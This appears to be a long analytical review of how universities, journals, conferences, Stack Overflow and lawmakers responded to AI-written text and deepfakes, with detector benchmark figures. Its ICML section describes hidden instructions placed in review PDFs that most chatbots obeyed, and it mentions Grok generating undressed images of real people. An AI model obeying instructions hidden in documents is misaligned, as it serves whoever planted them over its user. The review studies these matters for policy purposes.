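These counts describe Ansari's collection and are not estimates for all universities. Ansari chose the documents for variety, 26 of them came from the United Kingdom, and King's College London alone contributed nine. About ten were publishers' or editors' policies for authors, not rules for student work. A language model proposed the classifications, and Ansari checked them without a second reader. The documents also come from one period, so they don't show how many of these bodies ever had a ban to drop. A university that leaves the decision to staff may also have hundreds of course-level bans.

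A larger American collection shows that universities often publish both bans and permissions. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified nine recurring rules in 694 documents from 101 highly ranked universities. Rules against generating any content with AI appeared at 91 universities, as did rules permitting AI for specified purposes, so at least 81 universities published both. Disclosure rules appeared at 96, and all 101 told students to check with their instructor.

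The count of 91 universities with a prohibition shows that bans remain a normal part of the advice students receive. But a university in that count does not necessarily ban AI everywhere, because a single document from one department was enough to include it. The median university had six documents on AI, so a student might have to read several to find out which rule applied.

Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors. The instructors lacked reliable ways to verify whether students complied, even when a rule allowed AI. Students could manage short disclosures, but teachers learned too little from them about what the AI had done. A warning that passing off AI content as one's own was academic dishonesty could also lead students to hide even legitimate use, because they feared scrutiny.

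Universities that switched off their detectors, such as Washington State, Waterloo and Curtin, have generally kept some prohibitions as well.

A university can write supportively about AI and still punish students for using it in the wrong assignment. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) compared the language of education with the language of detection in the policies of 96 British institutions, and found the language of education much more common. The policies used "learning" 690 times and "guidance" 555 times, but they also used "misconduct" 570 times.

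### Australia's case for supervision

The link between failed detection and new rules is clearest in Australia. The national standards for higher education require students to demonstrate specified learning outcomes, and the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) enforces those standards. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that detecting AI use "with certainty" is "all but impossible". If nobody can tell whether a student or a chatbot did the work, a good mark is not reliable evidence that the student met the outcomes. The university then has trouble showing that its degrees meet the standards, even if it never accuses anyone of cheating.

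The premise that detectors failed holds up better than the general claim that they don't work. Detectors that catch nearly all unaltered chatbot text may deter careless cheats, but universities cannot use them to certify that every graduate has the skills the degree implies, because students who disguise their AI use receive the same certificate.

TEQSA describes three ways universities can deal with AI bans they cannot enforce. They can permit AI within limits, but allowing any use usually means allowing students to use it for the whole task. They can design tasks in which using AI doesn't affect whether students demonstrate the learning outcome. Or they can supervise students directly.

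TEQSA commissioned this non-binding advice from Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025). Danny Liu, one of the main contributors, works at the University of Sydney and helped defend its policy, so the similarity between the advice and Sydney's rules is not independent support for either.

Australian universities have followed three main pathways, which differ in where they place the supervised work.

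| Pathway | Where secure assessment takes place | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | At selected points across the degree | Fewer supervised tasks, and a view of students' progress over time | Teachers must coordinate closely, and flexible degrees are hard to fit in |
| Every unit | At least once in each unit, meaning each separate course or subject | Quick to introduce, and teachers keep control of their own units | Dozens of tasks to schedule, supervise and keep secure |
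| Combination | Across groups of units in some parts of the degree and within single units in others | Universities can introduce it in stages | Some outcomes may go unchecked, and students face inconsistent arrangements |

In a degree with 24 units, the second pathway requires at least 24 secure tasks. The first might require only six or eight, but a badly designed task would then do more damage. TEQSA considers the first pathway the most comprehensive response and the second a practical interim measure, but it acknowledges that few complex or flexible degrees have managed the first successfully.

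### How the two-lane design works

Sydney's division of assessments into secure and open ones is the best-known version of a design that several universities now use. A degree built this way works roughly as follows:

1. Teachers decide what graduates must be able to do, and which of those things they must be able to do without AI.
2. They choose the points at which students have to prove it, for example before entering the final year.
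3. At those points, an examiner confirms each student's identity and controls the conditions. The task can be a written exam, but also an oral exam, a presentation or a practical demonstration. The examiner may exclude AI or allow particular tools.
4. Students cannot pass without passing the secure task.
5. In the rest of their work, students may use AI, and teachers design the tasks on the assumption that they will.

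Without the fourth step, the supervision may achieve little. Suppose unsupervised coursework counts for 60% of the mark, a supervised exam for 40%, and the pass mark is 50%. A student whose AI-written coursework earns 80% already has 48 of the 50 marks needed and can pass with 5% in the exam. For this reason, secure tasks in the second of TEQSA's pathways are "hurdles" that students must pass whatever their other marks.

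According to Ansari, a secure task shows what a student can do unaided, while an open task shows how good the student's work is with the available tools. An employer may care about both, but if a university averages the two results into one mark, it is hard to tell which one the student was good at.

Many institutions have not gone this far. In 31 of Ansari's 55 documents, the institution defined named categories of AI use, often as a scale from no AI to full use. Ansari sees the field converging on both these scales and two-lane designs. The two are hard to reconcile in unsupervised work. Honest students can learn from a scale what their teacher wants, but if permitting any AI use in effect permits it for the whole task, the lower levels work only if students choose to comply.

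Ansari also distinguishes changes that provide assurance from those that only add temporary friction. For example, asking students to refer to a class discussion makes cheating less convenient only until a student gives a chatbot their notes. An oral exam provides assurance because it does not depend on what the latest model can do.

### England's regulator asks for more AI-free assessment

In England, failed detection has led the regulator, the Office for Students, to recommend more assessment without AI. It had encouraged universities to experiment with the technology in an earlier blog post, *Embracing innovation in higher education*. In November 2026, the regulator and Advance HE, a charity concerned with university teaching and governance, published research into AI in higher education. The research drew on round tables, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people from at least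 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives.

One of its conclusions was that universities could not rely on detectors to deter students or to deal with misuse afterwards. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, summarised such reliance as a "dead-end strategy". The accompanying guidance assumes that secure or closed assessment is likely to be the most effective way to confirm what students know. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who hold senior posts at the two organisations, wrote in *Making AI work for students* that effective assessment "will often require" forms that prevent students from using AI, such as exams, presentations and practical work.

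The regulator did not tell universities to ban AI from everything else. Fleming and Harrison-Graves praised the University of Bath, where every assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI. They also warned that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. Universities still have reason to take the advice seriously, because the regulator can sanction them if their assessments do not measure learning reliably, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

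Some of the coverage made the advice sound stricter. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026) reported that the regulator urged universities to *consider* returning to in-person and closed-book exams. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) noted that the Guardian had instead reported that universities "should return" to them, and argued that universities could protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. According to Rust, the widely repeated phrase that AI had made coursework "close to impossible" to assess came from a single respondent, so it expresses one person's view and does not measure how much coursework has become unreliable.

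telescoper (2026), an academic at Maynooth University in Ireland, went further in the blog *Universities and AI*, proposing that no unsupervised coursework should count towards a student's progression or final degree result. Students could still write essays and receive comments on them, but they could no longer gain marks by using a chatbot. This rule would make AI detection almost irrelevant to the value of a degree without banning AI from essays.

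Sydney and the English regulator both doubt that anyone can police unsupervised work, and both want supervised tests at important points in a degree. The English guidance looks stricter than Sydney's policy because it emphasised exams, whereas Sydney opened so much coursework to AI. The practical difference depends on how much of a degree each university decides to supervise.

Concern about the reputation of degrees also contributed to the English guidance. The government had promised in a policy paper to help the regulator assess AI's effect so that qualifications would not be compromised. Two weeks before the guidance appeared, the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) reviewed the same concern for members of Parliament. A regulator worried about employers' confidence in degrees has reason to prefer supervised exams, a visible safeguard that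 is easier to explain to the public than a redesigned essay.

School authorities have similar worries. New South Wales limited take-home work for its school-leaving qualification. On 18 November 2026, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, sent exam boards its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026). The letter also covered the misuse of wearable technology, which is an enforcement problem in supervised exams.

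### What supervised assessment costs

Supervision takes a lot of staff time. Giving 300 students a 20-minute oral exam with two examiners takes 200 hours of staff time. Written exams need fewer examiners per student, but staff still have to schedule them, find rooms and arrange supervision. At Sydney, where assignments far outnumber exams, supervising everything would have meant a very large expansion. McVitty notes that most English universities are trying to adapt with little money to invest.

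The cost depends on whether universities add secure tasks or reorganise the ones they have. TEQSA expects that a university that plans assessment across a whole degree may not need many of its existing supervised tests, and can redeploy the staff. The transition would still be expensive.

Exams can also disadvantage some students for reasons unrelated to what they know. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that replacing essays with oral exams will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding. Clear marking criteria or a choice of formats could reduce this problem, but each adds work. Some disabled students and students working in a second language told the English researchers that AI tools had removed barriers to their learning. A closed exam takes those tools away, so a university has to decide whether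 a tool helps a student show an ability or supplies the ability itself.

Unsupervised work is also unfair to some students. Students in the same research felt pressure to use AI, even when they doubted that it helped them learn, because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade. Those who do their own work may compete for marks with others who don't. Exams look worse than they are when their disadvantages are weighed against an ideal in which every student writes an essay without AI.

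The most serious objection to supervised tests is that they cannot measure some skills. Students cannot carry out a long research project in three hours without sources, or show how well they revise after criticism. Few graduate jobs resemble an exam, either. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026), a university provost called such exams a poor test of students' skills. TEQSA warns that staff may fall back on time-limited exams because they are familiar, which would reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities.

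There is also evidence that work done with AI can give a false picture of what students have learned. Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, in which those with unguided access to AI did much better during practice but scored lower on an exam taken without it in the same session. The trial supports testing some abilities without AI, but not every ability, and a course that teaches students to work with AI needs to assess that skill too.

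Fully online degrees cannot easily use supervised rooms, because their students may live in different countries. TEQSA wants universities to examine closely whether anything these students submit digitally can still prove that they learned. Deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice, could make even a live video exam less secure. Supervising these students may mean paying for local test centres or requiring them to travel.

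### Were the bans dropped, and was detection the reason?

Many bans were in force in 2023, but most of the American ones applied to individual courses, while Sydney's was a university-wide default. A university that let teachers choose among policies never had a ban of its own, so its later advice about responsible use did not reverse one. Teachers at the Texas university restricted AI in their own courses, and many later relaxed those restrictions.

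In most of these cases, universities narrowed their bans rather than abandoning them. They still forbid AI in supervised rooms and for particular tasks, and they often still treat having a chatbot do a whole assignment as misconduct. People at universities seem to understand the rules this way. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) tracked opinions among four groups in higher education from 2024 to 2026. All four generally agreed that using AI to complete coursework was inconsistent with academic integrity policies, and their answers did not change significantly, though they remained more positive about the general benefits of AI text tools.

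Failed detection partly explains why the bans narrowed. It was central to the reasoning in Australia, and it accounts for rules that depend on whether an examiner is present. It explains much less about Texas, where teachers continued to ban AI for work they could not observe. The timing in Texas also fits this explanation poorly, because rules there were still more permissive in autumn 2025, by which time the best commercial detectors had become far more accurate than those of 2023. Many teachers may have been unaware of the improvement or lacked access to the better tools.

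The number of students using AI may matter as much as the quality of detectors. Fleming and Harrison-Graves cite a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI for assessed work. Much of that use was probably allowed. But if a university banned AI completely and use stayed near that level, it could not enforce the ban even with a perfect detector, because it could not hold misconduct hearings for nearly all its students.

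The published studies do not distinguish between these explanations. A study could do so by tracking the same teachers' syllabi before and after their university cancelled its detector, and comparing them with the syllabi of teachers tracked over the same period at similar universities that kept one. If teachers are dropping bans because detection failed, bans on AI in take-home work should decline faster at the universities that cancelled their detectors.

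## What did publishers, conferences and online communities do after banning AI text?

Journals cannot supervise authors writing manuscripts the way universities can supervise students during a test. Even so, few academic publishers banned AI writing outright. In January 2023, Springer Nature and Elsevier ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author but let researchers use it if they disclosed how, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. The organizations that did ban AI text included the journal *Science*, a leading AI conference and the programming website Stack Overflow.

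### *Science* and ICML

In January 2023, *Science* and its sister journals banned AI-generated text, figures and images, and treated violations as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism. Editor-in-chief Thorp (2023) defended the rule on principle in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*. He accepted machines as tools for researchers but wrote that the finished work must come from "the wonderful computer in our heads".

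The journals lifted the ban on text that November. Authors could now use AI to write a paper if they disclosed this in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the full prompt and the tool's version, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, said that they had been waiting to see which uses scientists would accept, and that several editors' organisations had since changed their policies. Neither reason concerns detection, and the disclosure rule was no easier to enforce than the ban.

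*Science* kept part of its ban. Authors still needed an editor's permission for AI-generated images, and reviewers could not use AI at all, because that might breach the manuscript's confidentiality.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned generated text for its 2023 meeting but let authors use a language model to polish their own writing. ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* presents the ban as a one-year precaution. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and the organisers did not yet know whether its output counted as original or who owned it. They acknowledged that AI text was difficult to detect, planned no automated checks, and would investigate only if someone raised a significant concern about a paper. Because they expected this difficulty from the start, a later discovery that detectors didn't work is unlikely to explain any relaxation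 of the ban.

### Stack Overflow kept its ban but stopped enforcing it

Stack Overflow banned AI answers in 2022. According to Techzine, the site's reasons were that users expected answers from people, that AI could not reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could get one elsewhere.

Volunteer moderators enforced the ban until 29 May 2023. Stack Exchange, the company that runs the site and a network of similar ones, then privately told them to stop using detectors and, in general, to stop suspending users for AI content. The order, which Stack Exchange (2023) later published in full, relied on a test in which detectors labelled 32% of posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. Requiring several detectors to agree still left an error rate of about 12%. Moderators could also no longer act on writing style or on how quickly someone had answered. They could act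 only on a user's voluntary admission, or on text so obviously pasted that it amounted to one, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff.

These error rates were a good reason not to suspend anyone based on a detector alone, but the company misread one of them. Its test implied that at least one of the two detectors would flag about half of all human-written posts. The company instead warned that if moderators acted on a flag from either detector, about half of the flagged posts could be human-written. That share could be much lower if many of the posts checked were AI-generated, as was probably the case among posts that had already made someone suspicious.

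The company's evidence of bias was also inconclusive. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many AI suspensions as their level of participation would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company blamed the detectors, citing research that they misjudge people who write in a second language. But one user replied that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more.

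Moderators across the network went on strike in June. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), Stack Overflow described the strikers as a small group, 22% of all moderators, and said that suspensions of people with little or no posting history had risen dramatically. Some moderators replied that they had never relied on detectors. They also objected that the company had shown the public a milder version of the order than the one moderators had to follow.

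In August Stack Exchange withdrew the order and apologised. Under its interim policy, moderators could act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. At the moderators' request, the company kept the list of signs secret so that users could not work around it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether these signs lead to fewer false accusations than the detectors did.

Stack Overflow never lifted its ban, but it stopped enforcing it for about two months, leaving what one user called "a ban in name only". The company said it stopped because of false accusations, which is credible given how poor detectors were in 2023. It may also have had commercial motives, since it later experimented with its own AI answering tool. In July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still prohibited all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer.

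Stack Overflow's ban may have changed what people posted even though it was imperfectly enforced. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study that used Reddit as a comparison, found that users wrote their answers differently after the ban. Some of that change could have come from moderators deleting AI answers rather than from users writing fewer of them.

### A ban on AI in peer review at cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) lets authors use AI if they disclose it, but in late 2023 its journals banned reviewers from using it. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector over 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024.

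Texts from before ChatGPT's release served as a check on false positives. The detector wrongly flagged 0.22% of those abstracts, 0.07% of the methods sections and 0.03% of the reviewer comments. In 2024 it flagged far more:

| Type of text | Flagged in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 2,749 of 11,959 | 23% |
| Methods sections | 1,209 of 11,875 | 10% |
| Reviewer comments | 348 of 7,211 | 4.8% |

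The share of flagged abstracts ranged from about 12% at one journal to 33% at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. The detector could not tell whether AI had written a text or only translated or edited it, so the 23% includes many authors who may only have wanted help with their English.

Authors were allowed to use such help but had to report it, and fewer than 25% did. That figure comes from a Nature report relayed by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, which also identifies the detector as Pangram. Editors who notice undisclosed use may not act on it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three papers to review within two months that seemed largely AI-written and lacked an honest disclosure.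 All three journals declined to act, and some said they couldn't. This is one reviewer's experience and relies on Munger's ability to recognise AI text.

Reviewers could not use AI at all, so any correctly flagged comment was a violation. The detector flagged 348 of the 7,211 comments from 2024. At its false positive rate from before ChatGPT, it would have wrongly flagged about two, so nearly all of the flagged reviewers had probably broken the ban.

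The ban seems to have had only a brief effect. Evanko and Di Natale report that flagged reviewer comments dropped by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2023, but their figures show a fall of 26%, from 46 to 34. A change that small could be chance. Detections then began rising again. The 348 in 2024 average 87 a quarter, more than two and a half times the 34 in late 2023, if that figure also covers one quarter. Because the study tested only the effect of announcing a ban, it doesn't show what reviewers would do if they expected a penalty.

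### ICML's hidden markers

In 2025, ICML prohibited reviewers from using language models. Some senior researchers told the organisers that total bans were unrealistic, while others thought reviewers who delegated their work to AI were damaging peer review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers. Only 74 of 500 people answered the second. About 40% of them strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred allowing limited use.

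The conference therefore adopted two rules. Policy A prohibited AI at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use it to understand a paper, search for related work and polish their wording, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, as long as those who also reviewed were willing to follow it. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

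The organisers relaxed the ban for some reviewers and renewed it for the rest. Disagreement among reviewers explains this decision better than failed detection does. The organisers allowed polishing even though they knew it would make enforcement harder, since they could no longer use certain detectors on those reviews.

To enforce Policy A, ICML used a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. It works like a watermark, except that the organisers can add the signal without help from the company that runs the chatbot:

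1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. In the PDF that reviewers downloaded, they hid an instruction telling any AI to include both phrases in its review.
3. A reviewer who read the paper would not see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file usually obeyed it.
4. The organisers searched the Policy A reviews for the two phrases, and a person checked every match.

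*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports violations in 795 ICML reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were authors nominated under a rule that required one reviewer from each submission. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had been nominated for, about 2% of all submissions. It had no complaint about the papers themselves, so co-authors could lose a submission because of a colleague's conduct as a reviewer.

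A false accusation was very unlikely because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Unlike with an ordinary detector, a reviewer's writing style had little effect on the chance of a match. A review that happened to contain five phrases from the dictionary would have about a one in 1.4 billion chance of containing the two chosen for that paper. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the number ICML received, the chance of any false match would be about one in 18,000. The organisers' own figure for the Policy A reviews was one in 10,000.

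The method probably missed many violations. It could catch only reviewers who gave a chatbot the PDF and pasted its output into their review. A reviewer who had a chatbot expand their own notes would leave no marker. In ICML's tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could find the phrases and delete them. At one AI conference in 2025, 21% of reviews were probably AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Rules and reviewers differ between conferences, so that figure doesn't show how many violations ICML missed, but it suggests that 1% is an undercount.

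Nihar Shah, ICML's integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. The article's title, *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), suggests that some scientists objected.

### NeurIPS and the demand for an audit trail

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026, its chairs required people to write these papers themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and declare how they had used it. The chairs believed that AI text often reads smoothly but departs from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it, and they saw little benefit to the field (NeurIPS, 2026).

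The chairs then checked the submissions with Pangram. The software divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28%) scored 100%.

With long windows, a few AI-written sentences can cause the software to flag a few hundred words, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. They also tried both settings on ten papers that ChatGPT had written.

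| Window length | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |

Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less evidence for each decision, so some of the fall from 42.7% to 12.7% comes from missed AI text. If all the papers in the 42.7% had been entirely AI-written, and the detector had missed three in ten of them as it did in the test, about 30% of submissions would still have scored 90% or more. The rest of the fall, from about 30% to 12.7%, suggests that many papers mixed human and AI writing, though this estimate is rough because the test covered only ten papers.

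The chairs used the shorter windows and combined the scores with other evidence.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejection |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejection |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors proved compliance |

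In total, 178 papers faced rejection without a normal right of appeal. The other 123 also make up 12.7% of submissions, but they are a different group from the 12.7% that scored 90% or more.

For each of these 123 papers, the authors had until 15 June to provide an audit trail. They had to share a version history and identify a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many appeals succeeded. Each successful appeal would mean that the detector had scored a paper above 80% even though its authors had followed the rules.

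One objection to this procedure is that its scores may not be calibrated, meaning they may not correspond to a known chance that the authors broke the rule. The same papers received very different scores when the chairs changed the window length, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that AI wrote 90% of the paper or that its authors are 90% likely to have broken the rule. A similar problem came up in October 2026 in a dispute over a prize-winning short story, when *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discussed what a tool's general accuracy implies about one particular text.

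The chairs tested Pangram on the kinds of editing they allowed by having a language model proofread or lightly edit ten passages from papers published in 2022. Pangram flagged none, but with so few passages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%. Better evidence comes from 159 papers that another conference accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, none of which scored 50% or higher. Those papers show that the detector rarely flags work written without AI, but not how often it flags work that used AI for heavy line editing or translation, which the chairs classed as borderline.

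A second objection is that the chairs made authors prove their innocence. The policy had required a declaration about AI use but not a version history, so authors who followed it might not have kept the drafts they later needed. The lower threshold for undeclared use could also penalize honest authors. An author who truthfully declared no AI use and received a false score of 60% would face rejection, while one with the same score who declared some AI use would not.

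The chairs answered that outsiders often cannot tell responsible users of AI from irresponsible ones, and that reviewers should not bear the burden of doing so. They said authors who rely heavily on AI should keep records. The chairs also accepted that they would miss many violations in order to protect innocent authors. About 62% of submissions scored at least 50% on the shorter windows, but only half as many faced any action.

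ICLR avoided much of this dispute in 2026 by allowing AI use with disclosure. It used detectors only to choose which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should examine, and it acted only if they found concrete evidence, such as invented references. An accused author can check and contest that evidence, but a polished AI-written paper without obvious errors will probably pass.

### What made the renewed bans possible

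The improvement in detectors since 2023, which Jabarian and Imas had measured for Pangram, made the NeurIPS ban enforceable.

ICML's method worked without a better detector because the organisers supplied the file that every reviewer had to read, and because chatbots followed instructions hidden in it. Chatbots may not keep doing this. Attackers also hide instructions in documents, so AI companies have good reason to train their models to ignore hidden instructions.

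Prior consent mainly made punishment easier to justify, because nobody who strongly wanted to use AI had to accept the ban. NeurIPS authors had also promised to comply, but their track offered no alternative rule. Consent did not make violations easier to find, and 506 reviewers broke a rule they had agreed to follow.

ICML and NeurIPS needed control over their venues, but that control was not sufficient. AACR controlled its journals too, and its reviewers kept using AI. ICML and NeurIPS added a serious penalty that was easy to impose. A conference can reject a paper without a hearing, while a university that suspected 18% of its students would have to investigate each of them. A conference can also reasonably act on weaker evidence than a university because its mistakes do less harm. An author whose paper NeurIPS wrongly rejects loses time and perhaps a career opportunity but can submit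 it elsewhere, whereas a student wrongly found guilty of misconduct may lose a degree.

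## Why do deepfake laws ban some uses and permit others?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they didn't. Most deepfake laws cover either sexual images of people who did not consent to them or fake recordings of politicians around elections. Bans on sexual deepfakes have spread in the United States and Europe. Bans on political ones have fared worse. A court blocked much of California's, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced its own ban with labels. The same detectors are used for both kinds, so their accuracy cannot explain much of this difference.

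### How well detectors work on video, images and audio

Deepfake detectors perform poorly on the newest video benchmark. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 matching clips from seven recent video generators. Each clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and two scored below 0.5. The same nine had scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a collection of face swaps and similar manipulations.

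Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76% of the real clips but only 53% of the fakes. One generator produced its clips by continuing from the first frame of a real video. The volunteers called these clips fake 25% of the time and real clips fake 24% of the time, so they essentially could not tell the two apart.

Part of the problem is old training data. All nine detectors had learned from a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, whereas modern generators create the whole scene. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, its AUROC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on clips from either of two others brought no real overall gain. Retraining can therefore help detectors spot newer fakes, but developers cannot easily predict which training data will help. The benchmark left out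 commercial detectors, so it doesn't show how well the best of them would do.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial tools and 31 other models on 79 fake images and 21 real ones. It used deliberately difficult fakes, such as photographs in which AI had changed only a small area.

| Commercial tool | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
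| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Neural Defend classified 96% of the images correctly, though a tool that called every image fake would have been right about 79% of them. TruthScan and Hive used high thresholds, which avoided false flags but missed most fakes. Both had an AUROC of at least 0.9, so a lower threshold would have let them catch many more. The test included only 21 real images, so it provides little evidence about false positives.

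Free audio detectors also do badly on recent fakes. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight of them on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that when set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it missed 29% of the fakes and flagged 29% of the real recordings. MP3 compression, which many recordings undergo, raised its error rate to 48%, barely better than guessing. Commercial systems appear to be much better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about the company's own product, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%.

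In the video, image and speech benchmarks, researchers made or selected the fakes. An earlier benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Generators and detectors have changed since, so these figures no longer describe current tools.

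Even with a good detector, it would be hard to police a large platform where deepfakes are a small share of uploads. If 1,000 of a million uploads were deepfakes, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about ten wrong flags for every deepfake, even if the detector caught them all. The detector also could not distinguish illegal deepfakes from lawful uses of AI such as satire, dubbing and film effects.

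### Why sexual deepfakes are easier to ban

A ban on sexual deepfakes can work without a detector because nobody has to establish how an image was made. The ban depends on who appears in the image and whether they agreed, which that person usually knows.

The main American law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or AI-made. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images and any copies within 48 hours of a request, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance reprinted in the Hays Post (2026). Because the duty covers both kinds of image, a platform's staff don't have to decide whether AI made a reported image. Finding copies is also easier than finding deepfakes, since software can compare new uploads with the reported image.

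The FTC enforces the duty on platforms. By 20 May 2026, a day after the duty took effect, it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the agency asks victims to report any platform that misses the deadline. Warning letters carry no penalty, so these steps show that the agency is paying attention but not yet that platforms comply.

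The United Kingdom now has a 48-hour deadline too, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They consider deadlines insufficient because victims first have to find the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". That is about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

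The figure includes much more than finished deepfakes. Only eight members, all women (roughly 3% of the women), appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that showed their portrait or biography beside a link to a tool for undressing people. Many of the remaining results were search listings for pages that no longer existed or might never have contained an image. The audit is better evidence that such sites target women in politics than of how many have become victims.

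Removal on request can also harm people who post lawful images. A platform with 48 hours to act has good reason to remove first and check later, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that people would misuse it to take down legitimate content. The burden of proof shifts from the person reporting an image to the person who posted it, much as NeurIPS made suspected authors prove their innocence. The shift is easier to defend here because a platform can restore an image it wrongly removed, but a victim cannot undo the circulation of an unlawful one.

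### Banning the tools

Removing images does not stop the services that make them. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Police later arrested several people for using it to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from Musk's social network X, according to Techdirt. The company that runs a generator can see who requested an image, and a detector cannot get that evidence from the image itself.

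The European Union has since banned the tools. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added "nudification" systems to the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system in the EU in either of two cases:

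- the company intends the system to produce such material;
- the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

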